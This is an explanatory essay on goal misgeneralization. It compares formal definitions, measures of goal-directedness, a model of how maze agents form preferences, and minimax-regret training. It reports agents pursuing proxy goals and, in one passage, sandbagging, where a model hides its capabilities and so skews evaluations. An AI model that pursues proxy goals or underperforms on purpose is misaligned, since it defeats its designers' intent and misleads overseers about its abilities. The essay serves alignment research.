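Editing a network can show that an agent detected a coin and still ran past it. Researchers must then decide whether that counts as pursuing a different goal. The two main definitions of goal misgeneralization classify the standard examples the same way, but they can differ on an agent that moves skilfully and cannot recognise the object it should reach.

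### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues base their definition on a test that Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed in *Agents and Devices* (2018). The test compares two explanations of a system's behavior. In one, the system is a device, which follows a fixed rule for responding to its inputs. In the other, it is an agent, in the narrower sense of a system that chooses its actions to obtain some reward. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that describing something in terms of beliefs and goals makes sense when doing so helps predict its behavior.

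A falling stone is a device, because physics predicts its curved path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is better described as an agent. It only reacts to the position on the board, but the goal of winning at Go predicts its moves well and is much shorter to state than the network's enormous list of weights. So calling a system an agent doesn't imply that it plans or represents a goal internally.

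Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in an episode. Each explanation is a mixture, or weighted average, of many possibilities. For the agent explanation, the average is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\; p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$$

This is the average probability of the trajectory over every candidate reward $R$ the system could be pursuing. Each reward is weighted by its prior $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$, which is how plausible it is before anyone sees the trajectory. The probability under the device explanation, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is a similar average over every candidate rule, with a prior for each rule.

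Langosco and colleagues say a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the test environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories. Its most probable goal is then the reward $R$ that maximizes $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

### The gridworld calculation

Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They did not train any networks for this. Instead, they wrote scripts that imitate four kinds of policy, all starting from random squares:

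- The familiar case takes the shortest path to a goal that is always on the same square.
- The misgeneralizing policy takes the shortest path to that square after the goal has moved.
- The incapable policy knows only one memorised route. It moves at random for 50 steps, but if it crosses the route, it follows it to the goal.
- The robust policy takes the shortest path to the goal, wherever it is.

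There is one candidate reward for each accessible square and one for the goal's current position. The calculation allows for agents that make mistakes by averaging over every error rate from 0 to 1. The candidate devices observe only the kind of square that lies ahead in the direction of their last move.

Any particular trajectory has a tiny probability, so the table gives negative logarithms. A lower number means a better explanation.

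| Policy | Agent, $-\ln p_{\text{agt}}$ | Device, $-\ln p_{\text{dev}}$ | Published probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar case | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralizing | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Incapable | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The last column follows from the other two. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{A - D}}$$

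where $A$ and $D$ are the agent and device figures in the table. For the misgeneralizing policy, $A - D$ is $14.1 - 30 = -15.9$, and the probability is about 0.9999999. For the incapable policy, $A - D$ is 3, which gives 0.047 instead of the published 0.0674. Rounding can account for this. Figures that round to 72 and 69 can differ by anything from 2 to 4, and a difference of about 2.63 gives 0.0674.

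The misgeneralizing and robust policies both count as agents, so it is the low reward that marks the first as a goal failure.

The classification of the incapable policy is much less decisive. Fifty random choices among four directions have a negative log probability of $50 \ln 4 \approx 69.3$, so the device explanation predicts this policy about as well as chance does. The agent explanation does almost as well because it includes agents that make mistakes on most steps. Orseau and colleagues found a similar result for 100 random moves, with scores of 141.64 for the device and 144.11 for the agent. Pure chance would score about 138.6, which is better than either. A policy can therefore be classified as a device merely because a rule is the better of two poor explanations.

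### How the assumptions affect the verdict

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. A more realistic version would train an agent on every candidate reward and measure how often it produces the observed trajectory, but they say this is also intractable. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since multi-agent systems do not fit it naturally.

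One of the original experiments shows that the verdict can depend on which goals are considered. Orseau and colleagues moved a marker through a grid as if it were heading for one coloured balloon and then changed its mind. The device explanation scored 64.5, lower than the 92.1 for an agent with a single fixed goal, so the marker was classed as a device. When they allowed the agent to switch goals, its score fell to 30.3 and the verdict reversed. The gridworld calculation by Langosco and colleagues does not allow switching, which could matter for a maze agent that heads for the cheese in some situations and the corner in others.

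An agent can also lose much of its skill in a new environment and still meet this definition of goal misgeneralization. One marker took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the agent explanation still scored better, at 72.0 against 83.5.

Having too many candidate goals causes a different problem. If every square is a possible goal, an agent that gets stuck in a dead end may look as though reaching it was the goal. A researcher could exclude such goals as implausible, but would then be relying on their own judgement rather than on the trajectory.

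### Requiring the ability to do the intended task

Unlike the agents-and-devices definition, Shah and colleagues' definition requires the model to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. They count a model as capable of a task if people can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning might mean writing a better prompt or training the model a little more.

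Shah and colleagues call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended goal in the test setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. If the model is not capable of the intended goal, they call the result a capability generalization failure.

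They illustrate the idea with an imaginary assistant that books flights for a customer called Alice. It gives each flight a score

$$\theta_{\text{cost}} \cdot \text{cost} + \theta_{\text{stops}} \cdot \text{stops} + \theta_{\text{night}} \cdot \text{night}$$

and books the flight with the highest one. Alice's preferences correspond to weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant has learned 1, −5 and 2, which also explain her past choices, and so it later books her an expensive night flight. "Quick tuning" here means setting the three weights directly. The assistant is capable of choosing what Alice wants, because someone could correct the weights. It is not capable of choosing the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature for them.

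The distinction is clearest in this example, where one failure comes from wrong weights and the other from a missing feature. Real networks do not have three labelled weights, however, and Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

The definition in "Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. In one of the paper's examples, Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, received ten example dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two variables before evaluating an expression. When it was then asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?" and then gave the right answer. It could do the arithmetic, but behaved as though it had to ask at least one question.

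### A moved coin that the agent cannot recognise

Suppose a CoinRun agent clears every obstacle and runs to the end of the level, but its network cannot recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. This is goal misgeneralization under the agents-and-devices definition, because the agent's path fits the goal of reaching the end, its reward is low, and the calculation does not depend on what the network detected. Langosco and colleagues accept this consequence, since they introduce the term with an agent that might not recognise a moved coin and competently goes to the wrong place.

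Under the definition from Shah and colleagues, the type of failure depends on how much further training the agent needs on levels with moved coins before it collects them. If it needs only a little, it was already capable and the failure is goal misgeneralization, but if it needs a lot of training to learn to recognise the coins, the failure is one of capability.

Shah and colleagues list CoinRun as an example of goal misgeneralization. In their replication, the agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it was probably collecting coins by accident. The coin therefore had little influence on the agent's behaviour, but this could be because the agent didn't see the coin or because it didn't value it. They also trained agents with more varied coin positions, and those agents did collect moved coins. This shows that the network can learn the task, but not how quickly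 the original agent could learn it.

Comparing tuning with training from scratch also makes capability too easy to establish. A new network has to learn to jump, avoid enemies and cross gaps before it can reach many coins. The CoinRun agent already has those skills, so it would probably learn the task much faster even if it had to learn to detect coins from scratch.

A fairer comparison would be to fine-tune two copies of the trained agent, one to collect coins and the other to collect an unfamiliar object that is equally visible and appears in the same places. If the first copy learned faster, the original network probably already had some ability to recognise or approach coins. If both learned at the same rate, there would be less reason to call the original failure goal misgeneralization.

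### Pong, inventory icons and other disputed cases

The table applies the two definitions to several cases. The entries are inferences from the wording of the definitions, not calculated results.

| Case | Agents-and-devices definition | Definition that requires capability |
|---|---|---|
| Agent detects a moved coin but ignores it | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization, if brief tuning makes it collect coins |
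| Agent cannot recognise a moved coin | Goal misgeneralization | Probably a capability failure, unless brief tuning fixes it |
| Pong agent faces an opponent that stands still | Unclear | Probably a capability failure |
| Pong agent cannot see the opponent's paddle | Capability failure | Capability failure |
| Agent chases key icons in the inventory display | Probably goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization, if approaching icons counts as a task |
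| Gopher asks "What's 6?" | Unclear | Goal misgeneralization |

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. Similarly, the Pong agent, which uses its opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is, might be following the rule "if the other paddle is higher, move up" or pursuing the goal of keeping the paddles level. The agents-and-devices test would have little basis for choosing between them, and a small change to the prior could decide the result. Gopher's question is also hard to classify, because "ask first, then answer" could be a simple rule or a goal.

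The capability requirement is more useful for Pong. To beat an opponent that stands still, the agent has to follow the ball. It seems to have learned little about how to do this, which suggests a capability failure. That conclusion would change if a short period of tuning were enough to make the agent win.

However, Shah and colleagues apply their definition broadly. They discuss an image classifier whose training pictures of wolves all contained snow, and which then called any animal in snow a wolf, and they suggest that its goal was to detect snow. If that is a goal, keeping two paddles level could be one too. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious and say that the two kinds of failure are difficult to separate outside reinforcement learning. Within it, they can roughly identify capability with understanding how the environment works and the goal with understanding the reward. A classifier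 only labels images, so this distinction can't be drawn for it.

The agent that chased the inventory icons in Keys and Chests had been opening chests in the same level, so it was capable of the intended task. It is harder to say what other goal it was pursuing. Shah and colleagues' definition requires a non-trivial task on which the model does nearly as well as possible. Collecting the icons doesn't qualify, because the game doesn't allow it. The agent did succeed at getting close to pictures of keys, and if that counts as a task, the case is goal misgeneralization.

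In another of their examples, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. The agent destroyed nearly all of them, then earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to chop sustainably. Shah and colleagues class this as goal misgeneralization because the agent could chop trees at different speeds. Its slow recovery may not mean that it was unable to learn the intended task quickly, because with almost no trees left it had very little experience to learn from. The speed of tuning depends on the training data as well as on the agent's existing abilities.

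### Whether behaviour can separate goals from competence

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a more basic objection. They represent a decision-maker as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns the reward into a policy, $p(R) = \pi$. The planner includes all the decision-maker's skill, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

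They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. The proof is short, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. A CoinRun agent that runs to the end of every level therefore has at least these explanations:

- It wants to reach the end and plans well.
- It wants the coin, but its planning always sends it to the end.
- It wants to avoid the end and always chooses the worst action for that purpose.
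- It wants nothing and runs to the end automatically.

Each one predicts the same action in every situation, so testing the agent in more levels cannot distinguish them.

A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Take any planner and reward that produce the policy $\pi$. A short extra program can run them to obtain $\pi$, then define a planner $p_\pi$ that always outputs $\pi$ and pair it with a reward of zero. This gives

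$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $c$ is a small constant in any reasonable programming language. The explanation on which the agent wants nothing is therefore never much more complex than the best alternative. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little, so simplicity does not rule out the agent that wants the opposite and always chooses badly.

They also argue that sensible accounts of human preferences are more complex than these empty ones, because human biases are intricate. This argument may not apply to game-playing agents, since "go to the corner by the shortest path" is a very simple account of a maze agent. But the inequality still means that simplicity alone gives little reason to prefer that account.

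Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rewards or planners that do not come from observation. The agents-and-devices calculation includes the assumption that an agent usually takes the best action for its goal and otherwise makes random mistakes. Under that assumption, an agent whose goal was the coin would be very unlikely to run past it in level after level.

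The assumption that mistakes are random is weakest for perceptual failures, because these produce systematic mistakes. An agent that cannot detect buzzsaws will run into them repeatedly, and under this assumption the collisions can look like evidence that the agent's goal is to hit buzzsaws. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same general point about people, noting that methods that assume random error give misleading results when someone repeatedly makes poor choices.

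### Whether one dimension of robustness is enough

A commenter on Mikulik's note about two dimensions of robustness used this result to question the whole framework. The commenter asked why two dimensions would be better than one if nobody can divide a policy into a planner and a reward.

Another commenter replied that the paper shows only that observers need additional assumptions, and that they usually have additional information. People can often tell whether someone else failed through incompetence or had a different aim, and researchers can test a model by fine-tuning it or changing its prompt. The commenter also gave the example of robots that plan by searching for actions that score well on a reward their designers wrote. Such a robot may do badly in a new environment because its search fails to find a good plan. The designers know what reward it uses, so they would naturally blame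 the failure on incompetence.

The theorem assumes that an observer knows only the policy, so the reply is right that fine-tuning gives information the theorem leaves out. Two networks can have identical policies but different weights, and when fine-tuned, one may learn to collect coins much faster than the other. Editing a network's activations can reveal further differences.

Treating quick tuning as a sign of a wrong goal assumes that skills are slow to learn and goals are quick to change. This is often reasonable in a game where most of the training goes into learning to move. But some perceptual faults are also easy to fix. If the experimenters turn an agent's view upside down, a small change near the input could restore all its skill, although nothing was wrong with its goal. A goal could also be hard to change if it influences behaviour through many parts of the network.

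William_S's proposal for measuring competence, also made under Mikulik's note, has a related weakness. The method first infers a reward from the agent's behaviour, which requires an assumption about how competent the agent is. If it assumes that an agent stuck behind a crate is acting optimally, it may infer a reward for being there, and the agent will then appear fully competent.

A single score is still not enough. Langosco and colleagues could count deaths and missed coins separately without deciding what the agent's goal was. The theorem limits what researchers can conclude about why the two outcomes differ, but they cannot see that difference from a single score.

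### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Later work replaces the yes-or-no question with a degree of goal-directedness. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts a policy's actions than random choice does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

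Here $U$ is the proposed goal, $a_t$ is the action in situation $s_t$, and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. The model policy $\pi_\beta$ pursues $U$ with a reliability set by $\beta$, and is otherwise as random as possible. Choosing the best $\beta$ allows for both skilled and unskilled agents.

In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50. A random prediction has −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

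The same formula can describe a cue conflict. Suppose that the cheese is always on the right in training and is equally often on either side in the test. Scoring the mouse on two possible goals gives these results:

| Mouse | MEG for reaching the cheese | MEG for going right |
|---|---|---|
| Training, always goes right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Test, always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |
| Test, always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
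| Test, moves at random | 0 | 0 |

The training data cannot separate the two goals. In the test, the second column shows whether a mouse that has stopped reaching the cheese is still pursuing something. With only the first column, the misgeneralizing mouse and the random one would look the same. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score may be misleadingly low if an agent is pursuing something nobody thought to measure.

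MEG can also attribute too narrow a goal to an agent. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a small grid with up to four equally good goal squares. An optimal policy went to the nearest ones, so a reward for only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did. A researcher who searched for the best-fitting goal might conclude that this agent had learned a proxy, even though it was doing what its designers intended.

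MEG has other limits as a diagnosis. A policy that reliably does the opposite of a goal scores as highly as one that achieves it, unless the researcher adds a sign to the formula. MEG compares each goal with random choice rather than with a simple rule, so a mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese by reflex gets the same score as one that plans its route. Calculating MEG also requires running different policies in the environment and may be intractable for large problems.

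*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both MEG and attempts to find goals inside networks, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this, since they describe their result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's prior knowledge. A diagnosis that depends on some assumptions can still be useful, but researchers need to state which goals and alternative rules they considered so that others can check whether a different choice changes the result.

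### Comparing a task with its component skills

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure competence separately. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full capability} - \text{random performance}}$$

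A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did not solve the task perfectly. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

Estimating performance at full capability is the hard part. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contains random error. The researchers first record the model's errors on a separate task, in which it only has to estimate a block's height. They then simulate the tower task many times. In each simulation, they add recorded errors to the true heights, pick the two blocks that appear tallest, and record the true height of the resulting tower.

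For example, suppose two random blocks would make a tower 15.0 cm tall on average, the simulation predicts 17.4 cm, and the model's towers average 16.8 cm. The model's goal-directedness would be $1.8/2.4 = 0.75$.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but continued after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the predicted level.

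These results show that a model can have a skill without using it fully, but not that it was pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues measured only the goal in the prompt, and suggest that earlier training to finish quickly or write short answers could compete with it. Poor planning could also lower the score if a model did not understand how to combine the smaller tasks, although judging from the logs, the models nearly always seem to have understood this.

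A similar method could help explain why an agent passes the moved coin. Researchers could test whether the agent approaches a coin in a short, empty level, and use the result to predict how many coins it should collect in ordinary levels. If it collected far fewer, the cause would be something other than a lack of skill. But researchers cannot instruct a CoinRun agent to try, so a failure in the empty level would not show whether it lacked the skill or the tendency to approach coins. The method works better for language models because they can follow a separate instruction for each component.

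Even with language models, the method assumes that the model makes a full effort on the smaller tasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, as one reason not to rely on behaviour alone, though it describes the current evidence for deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal. A model that held back on the smaller tasks would lower its predicted performance on the full task, which would raise its goal-directedness score. If it then did well on the full task, the score could exceed 1, which Everitt and colleagues interpret as a sign that the researchers have misjudged its capabilities.

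## Predicting and changing which goal is learned

Measures such as MEG describe an agent after training. If researchers could predict an agent's goal from its training, they could change the training before the agent reached a situation where the goal mattered. Jason Brown and Edward Young attempt this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that move around a small maze.

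### Choices between unfamiliar objects

The maze is eight squares by eight, and its layout changes in every episode. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The goals are crosses, pluses, diamonds and rings in red, blue or black. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of these 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent and trained the copies for another 3 million steps, each on one of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108. Further agents trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze brought the total to 298.

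The tests used 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never belonged to a goal. Brown and Young put each of the 276 possible pairs in the maze for 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first, and how often it reached neither.

They then asked whether a single score per object could summarise an agent's choices. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the scores of two objects, the predicted chance that the agent picks $A$ is

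$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

which is the Elo formula that chess organisations use to rank players. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores picked the favoured object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, not counting near-ties, where the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points.

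This is strong evidence against random breakdown. An agent that wandered aimlessly would reach both objects about equally often. Chance would decide which came out ahead in each pair, independently of the other pairs, so the predictions would be right about half the time. The scores are also unlikely to fit by coincidence, because 24 numbers have to account for 276 comparisons. If an agent prefers a red cross to a blue ring by 3 to 1, and the blue ring to a black plus by 2 to 1, then under the formula it must prefer the red cross to the black plus by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Nothing in training rewarded the agents for this consistency.

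An agent with a consistent ranking may still have a systematic fault in perception. An agent that could detect only crosses would rank every cross above everything else, and simple scores would predict its choices very well. Consistency also does not guarantee competence. Brown and Young treated "neither object" as a competitor with a score of zero, and the other objects scored below it on average because the agents typically did not pursue most objects.

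### Early goals persist

Brown and Young found that an agent's preferences depend on the objects it learned to reach earlier in training, not only on the last one. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. To test whether this was general, they compared agents whose first goal had a particular feature with agents whose training was the same except that another feature took its place. The first group valued the feature much more, even though the second stage of training had never rewarded it.

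An agent's earlier training also limited what it learned later. When an agent trained first on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross, its preference for red grew, but it came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It could already find the new goal by its colour, so it had less to gain from learning the shape. Some agents switched goals without the usual drop in reward, because they had already learned to approach objects with one of the new goal's features.

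Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. As a result of this effect in agents, the order of training can matter when two goals share a feature. Crosses attracted the agent less when they appeared in the second goal than in the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

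### Shape over colour, usually

On average, shape influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the most influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least. But the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects strongly and diamonds only weakly.

In earlier maze experiments, by contrast, an agent favoured colour over shape, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young attribute their own result to convolutional networks, which earlier research had found to classify objects by shape more than by colour. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent that chose the yellow gem also used a convolutional network.

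The images may matter more. The line in the earlier experiment often disappeared when the game shrank the picture, which would have made shape a poor guide. In Brown and Young's maze, every object fills a 16-by-16-pixel square, so a cross and a ring always look different. Yellow also uses two colour channels, while red, green and blue use one each. Neither study shows that reinforcement learning agents generally prefer shape or colour.

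Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. Changing only the seed had produced different preferences in the five-by-five maze, so the red-diamond agent could be an unusual run rather than evidence that diamonds are hard to learn. They reply that their many overlapping combinations of goals partly substitute for repeated seeds. This is reasonable for averages, such as the stronger influence of shape, but less so for any individual agent. They also used only one network design, one algorithm (PPO), one type of maze and at most two stages of training.

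### A model of how preferences form

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young built a model that simulates training without running the maze or the network. They call the method latent policy gradients. It describes an object by a list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones, which mark the colour and shape it has. The agent's learned preferences are ten adjustable numbers, $w$. A table of numbers $S$, the saliency matrix, sets how strongly each feature responds to them. The value of an object is

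$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

and in a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the agent reaches $a$ with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b}}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.

The model then adjusts $w$ in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach its training goal $g$. It also gives some credit for randomness, in an amount set by $\tau$, so that the agent never becomes perfectly reliable. With no other object in the maze, each step is proportional to

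$$(1 - \tau v_g)\,\sigma(v_g)\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(v_g)\bigr)\, S^{\mathsf T}\phi_g$$

where $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ is the predicted chance of reaching the goal. The direction of the step, $S^{\mathsf T}\phi_g$, depends only on the goal's features and their saliency. The steps shrink to nothing when $v_g$ reaches $1/\tau$, so training that starts at $w_0$ and runs to the end gives

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot S w_0}{\|S^{\mathsf T}\phi_g\|^2}\; S^{\mathsf T}\phi_g$$

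The fraction is the value the goal still lacks divided by the value each unit of change adds. The model uses the same formula for a second stage of training, starting from the weights the first stage produced.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose there are two features, shape and colour, with saliencies of 2 and 1, so that $S$ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weights start at zero, the target value $1/\tau$ is 4, and the goal has both features, so $\phi_g = (1, 1)$. Then $S^{\mathsf T}\phi_g = (2, 1)$, its squared length is 5, and

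$$w = \frac{4}{5}\,(2, 1) = (1.6,\ 0.8)$$

An object with only the goal's shape is worth $2 \times 1.6 = 3.2$, and one with only its colour is worth $1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$. If the agent reaches one of the two, the chance that it is the object with the right shape is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(3.2 - 0.8)}} \approx 0.92$$

Shape is twice as salient as colour but ends up with four times the value, because saliency affects both how far a feature's weight moves in training and how much that weight adds to an object's value.

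The same agent then trains on a second goal that has the same colour but a new shape, also with a saliency of 2. The shared colour already gives this goal a value of 0.8, which is 3.2 too low. Applying the formula again gives the values in the table.

| Feature | After the first goal | After the second goal | Trained on the second goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old shape | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0 |
| Shared colour | 0.80 | 1.44 | 0.80 |
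| New shape | 0 | 2.56 | 3.20 |

The old shape keeps its value, the shared colour gains value, and the new shape gains less than it would have without the earlier training. Brown and Young found the same effects in their agents. In this example, the agent would choose its old goal over the one it had just trained on about 65% of the time, because the old shape is still worth more than the new one.

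In this simple version of the model, nothing reduces the value of the old shape, because a goal that lacks a feature gives no information about it. If the old object is in the maze during the second stage but earns nothing, the agent can fail by going to it, and each training step then moves the weights away from the old object's features and towards the goal's. Under this model, designers who want to weaken a proxy should show it to the agent without reward rather than leave it out.

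### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers to all 298 agents: 55 entries in the saliency matrix, the value of $\tau$ and a common starting weight. The real network has 4.8 million parameters. The table compares the model with simpler versions by their loss, which measures the gap between predicted and observed outcomes. The right-hand column, calculated from these losses, shows where each version falls between uniform guessing and the best result possible with a separate score for every object and agent.

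| Model | Prediction loss | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.3679 | 0% |
| Uses only the last stage of training | 0.2041 | 59% |
| No effects between different features | 0.1765 | 69% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.1534 | 78% |
| Full model | 0.1513 | 79% |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent | 0.0921 | 100% |

When Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories, the loss rose only slightly, to 0.1532, so the model is not just memorising the agents used to fit it. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted agents with two stages much better than guessing, with a loss of 0.1851 compared with 0.3776.

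The agent's training history matters, since predictions based only on the last stage are much worse. The order of the stages matters much less, although Brown and Young did observe order effects when goals shared a feature. Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not fully capture those effects. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which would be wrong for an agent that wanted red crosses but no other red objects or crosses.

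The fitted saliencies are consistent with the diamond being the exception among the shapes. The estimated learning strength is 8.9 for crosses and 6.1 for rings and pluses, but only 3.5 for diamonds, below the 4.5 for red. An agent trained on a red diamond should therefore learn more about red than about diamonds, as this one did.

These strengths don't distinguish features that are hard to detect from features that are easy to ignore. The model gives diamonds a low saliency whether the network barely detects them or detects them clearly but training attaches little value to them. It can therefore predict which object an agent will reach, but it can't be used to tell why the agent passed over the other one.

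### Training on the levels where an agent loses most

If developers expect an agent to follow the wrong feature, they can add training levels in which that feature does not lead to the goal. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels helped considerably, but this approach requires knowing in advance which feature the agent will follow. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a method that does not require this knowledge.

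Standard training maximises the average reward over the training levels. The alternative uses regret, which is how much less reward a policy $\pi$ earns in a level $\theta$ than the best possible policy would:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\, G(\pi;\theta)$$

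Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, and an agent that always goes to the corner loses 0.5 in each of them. Its average loss is 0.005, which ordinary training may never eliminate, but its maximum regret is 0.5. If the cheese were away from the corner in only one level in a million, the average loss would almost vanish and the maximum regret would still be 0.5. An opponent that chooses training levels to maximise regret would keep choosing levels where the cheese is away from the corner until the agent learned to go to the cheese.

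Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training on the levels where the agent gets the least reward, but the agents did not learn to play well even in ordinary levels. In the cheese game, walls sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese, so no policy can get any reward. These impossible levels made up around 80% of the levels selected for training, compared with about 18% of ordinary generated levels. Their regret is zero because even the best policy gets no reward, so an opponent that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing them.

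### What the theorem guarantees

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its average reward will be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible however the distribution of levels changes. This holds because, when the policy can observe everything relevant about a level, some policy is optimal in every level and has a maximum regret of zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore on average over any mixture of levels.

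This guarantee rules out a failure to navigate as well as a wrong goal, because the policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ in every level. But it covers only levels that training could have generated. If these include every position of the cheese but only one background, the theorem does not apply to levels with a new background, and a perceptual distractor failure could still occur.

The theorem also depends on other assumptions. The reward must be correct in the rare levels, which designers may have thought about least. The opponent must find the levels with the highest regret, though if it falls slightly short, the guarantee weakens only by that amount. If the agent cannot observe everything relevant, there may be no policy that does well in every level. Some worst-case regret is then unavoidable, and the agent may have no incentive to improve in easier levels once its regret there is below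 that amount.

### Results in the grid games

Real training can't search every level, so the experiments used two approximations. Prioritized level replay generates random levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores 4,096 of those with the highest estimates for training. ACCEL also creates new levels by making small changes to stored ones, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into one that separated the two goals.

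Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret in two ways. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's recent average reward in a level from the highest reward it has earned there. The idealised one uses a program that calculates the best possible reward exactly, which is feasible in a small grid but not in most real tasks.

In the game with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned to go to the cheese when only 1% of levels separated the goals, and some did so at even lower shares. Standard training needed about 10%. The regret-based methods disproportionately selected these levels, as the theory predicts. ACCEL with exact regret avoided the failure in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

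These agents received a grid of yes-or-no values instead of a picture, with a separate layer for the cheese. No object could blur, shrink or blend into the background, so the experiment is a fairly clean test of goals, although the network could still learn to ignore the cheese layer.

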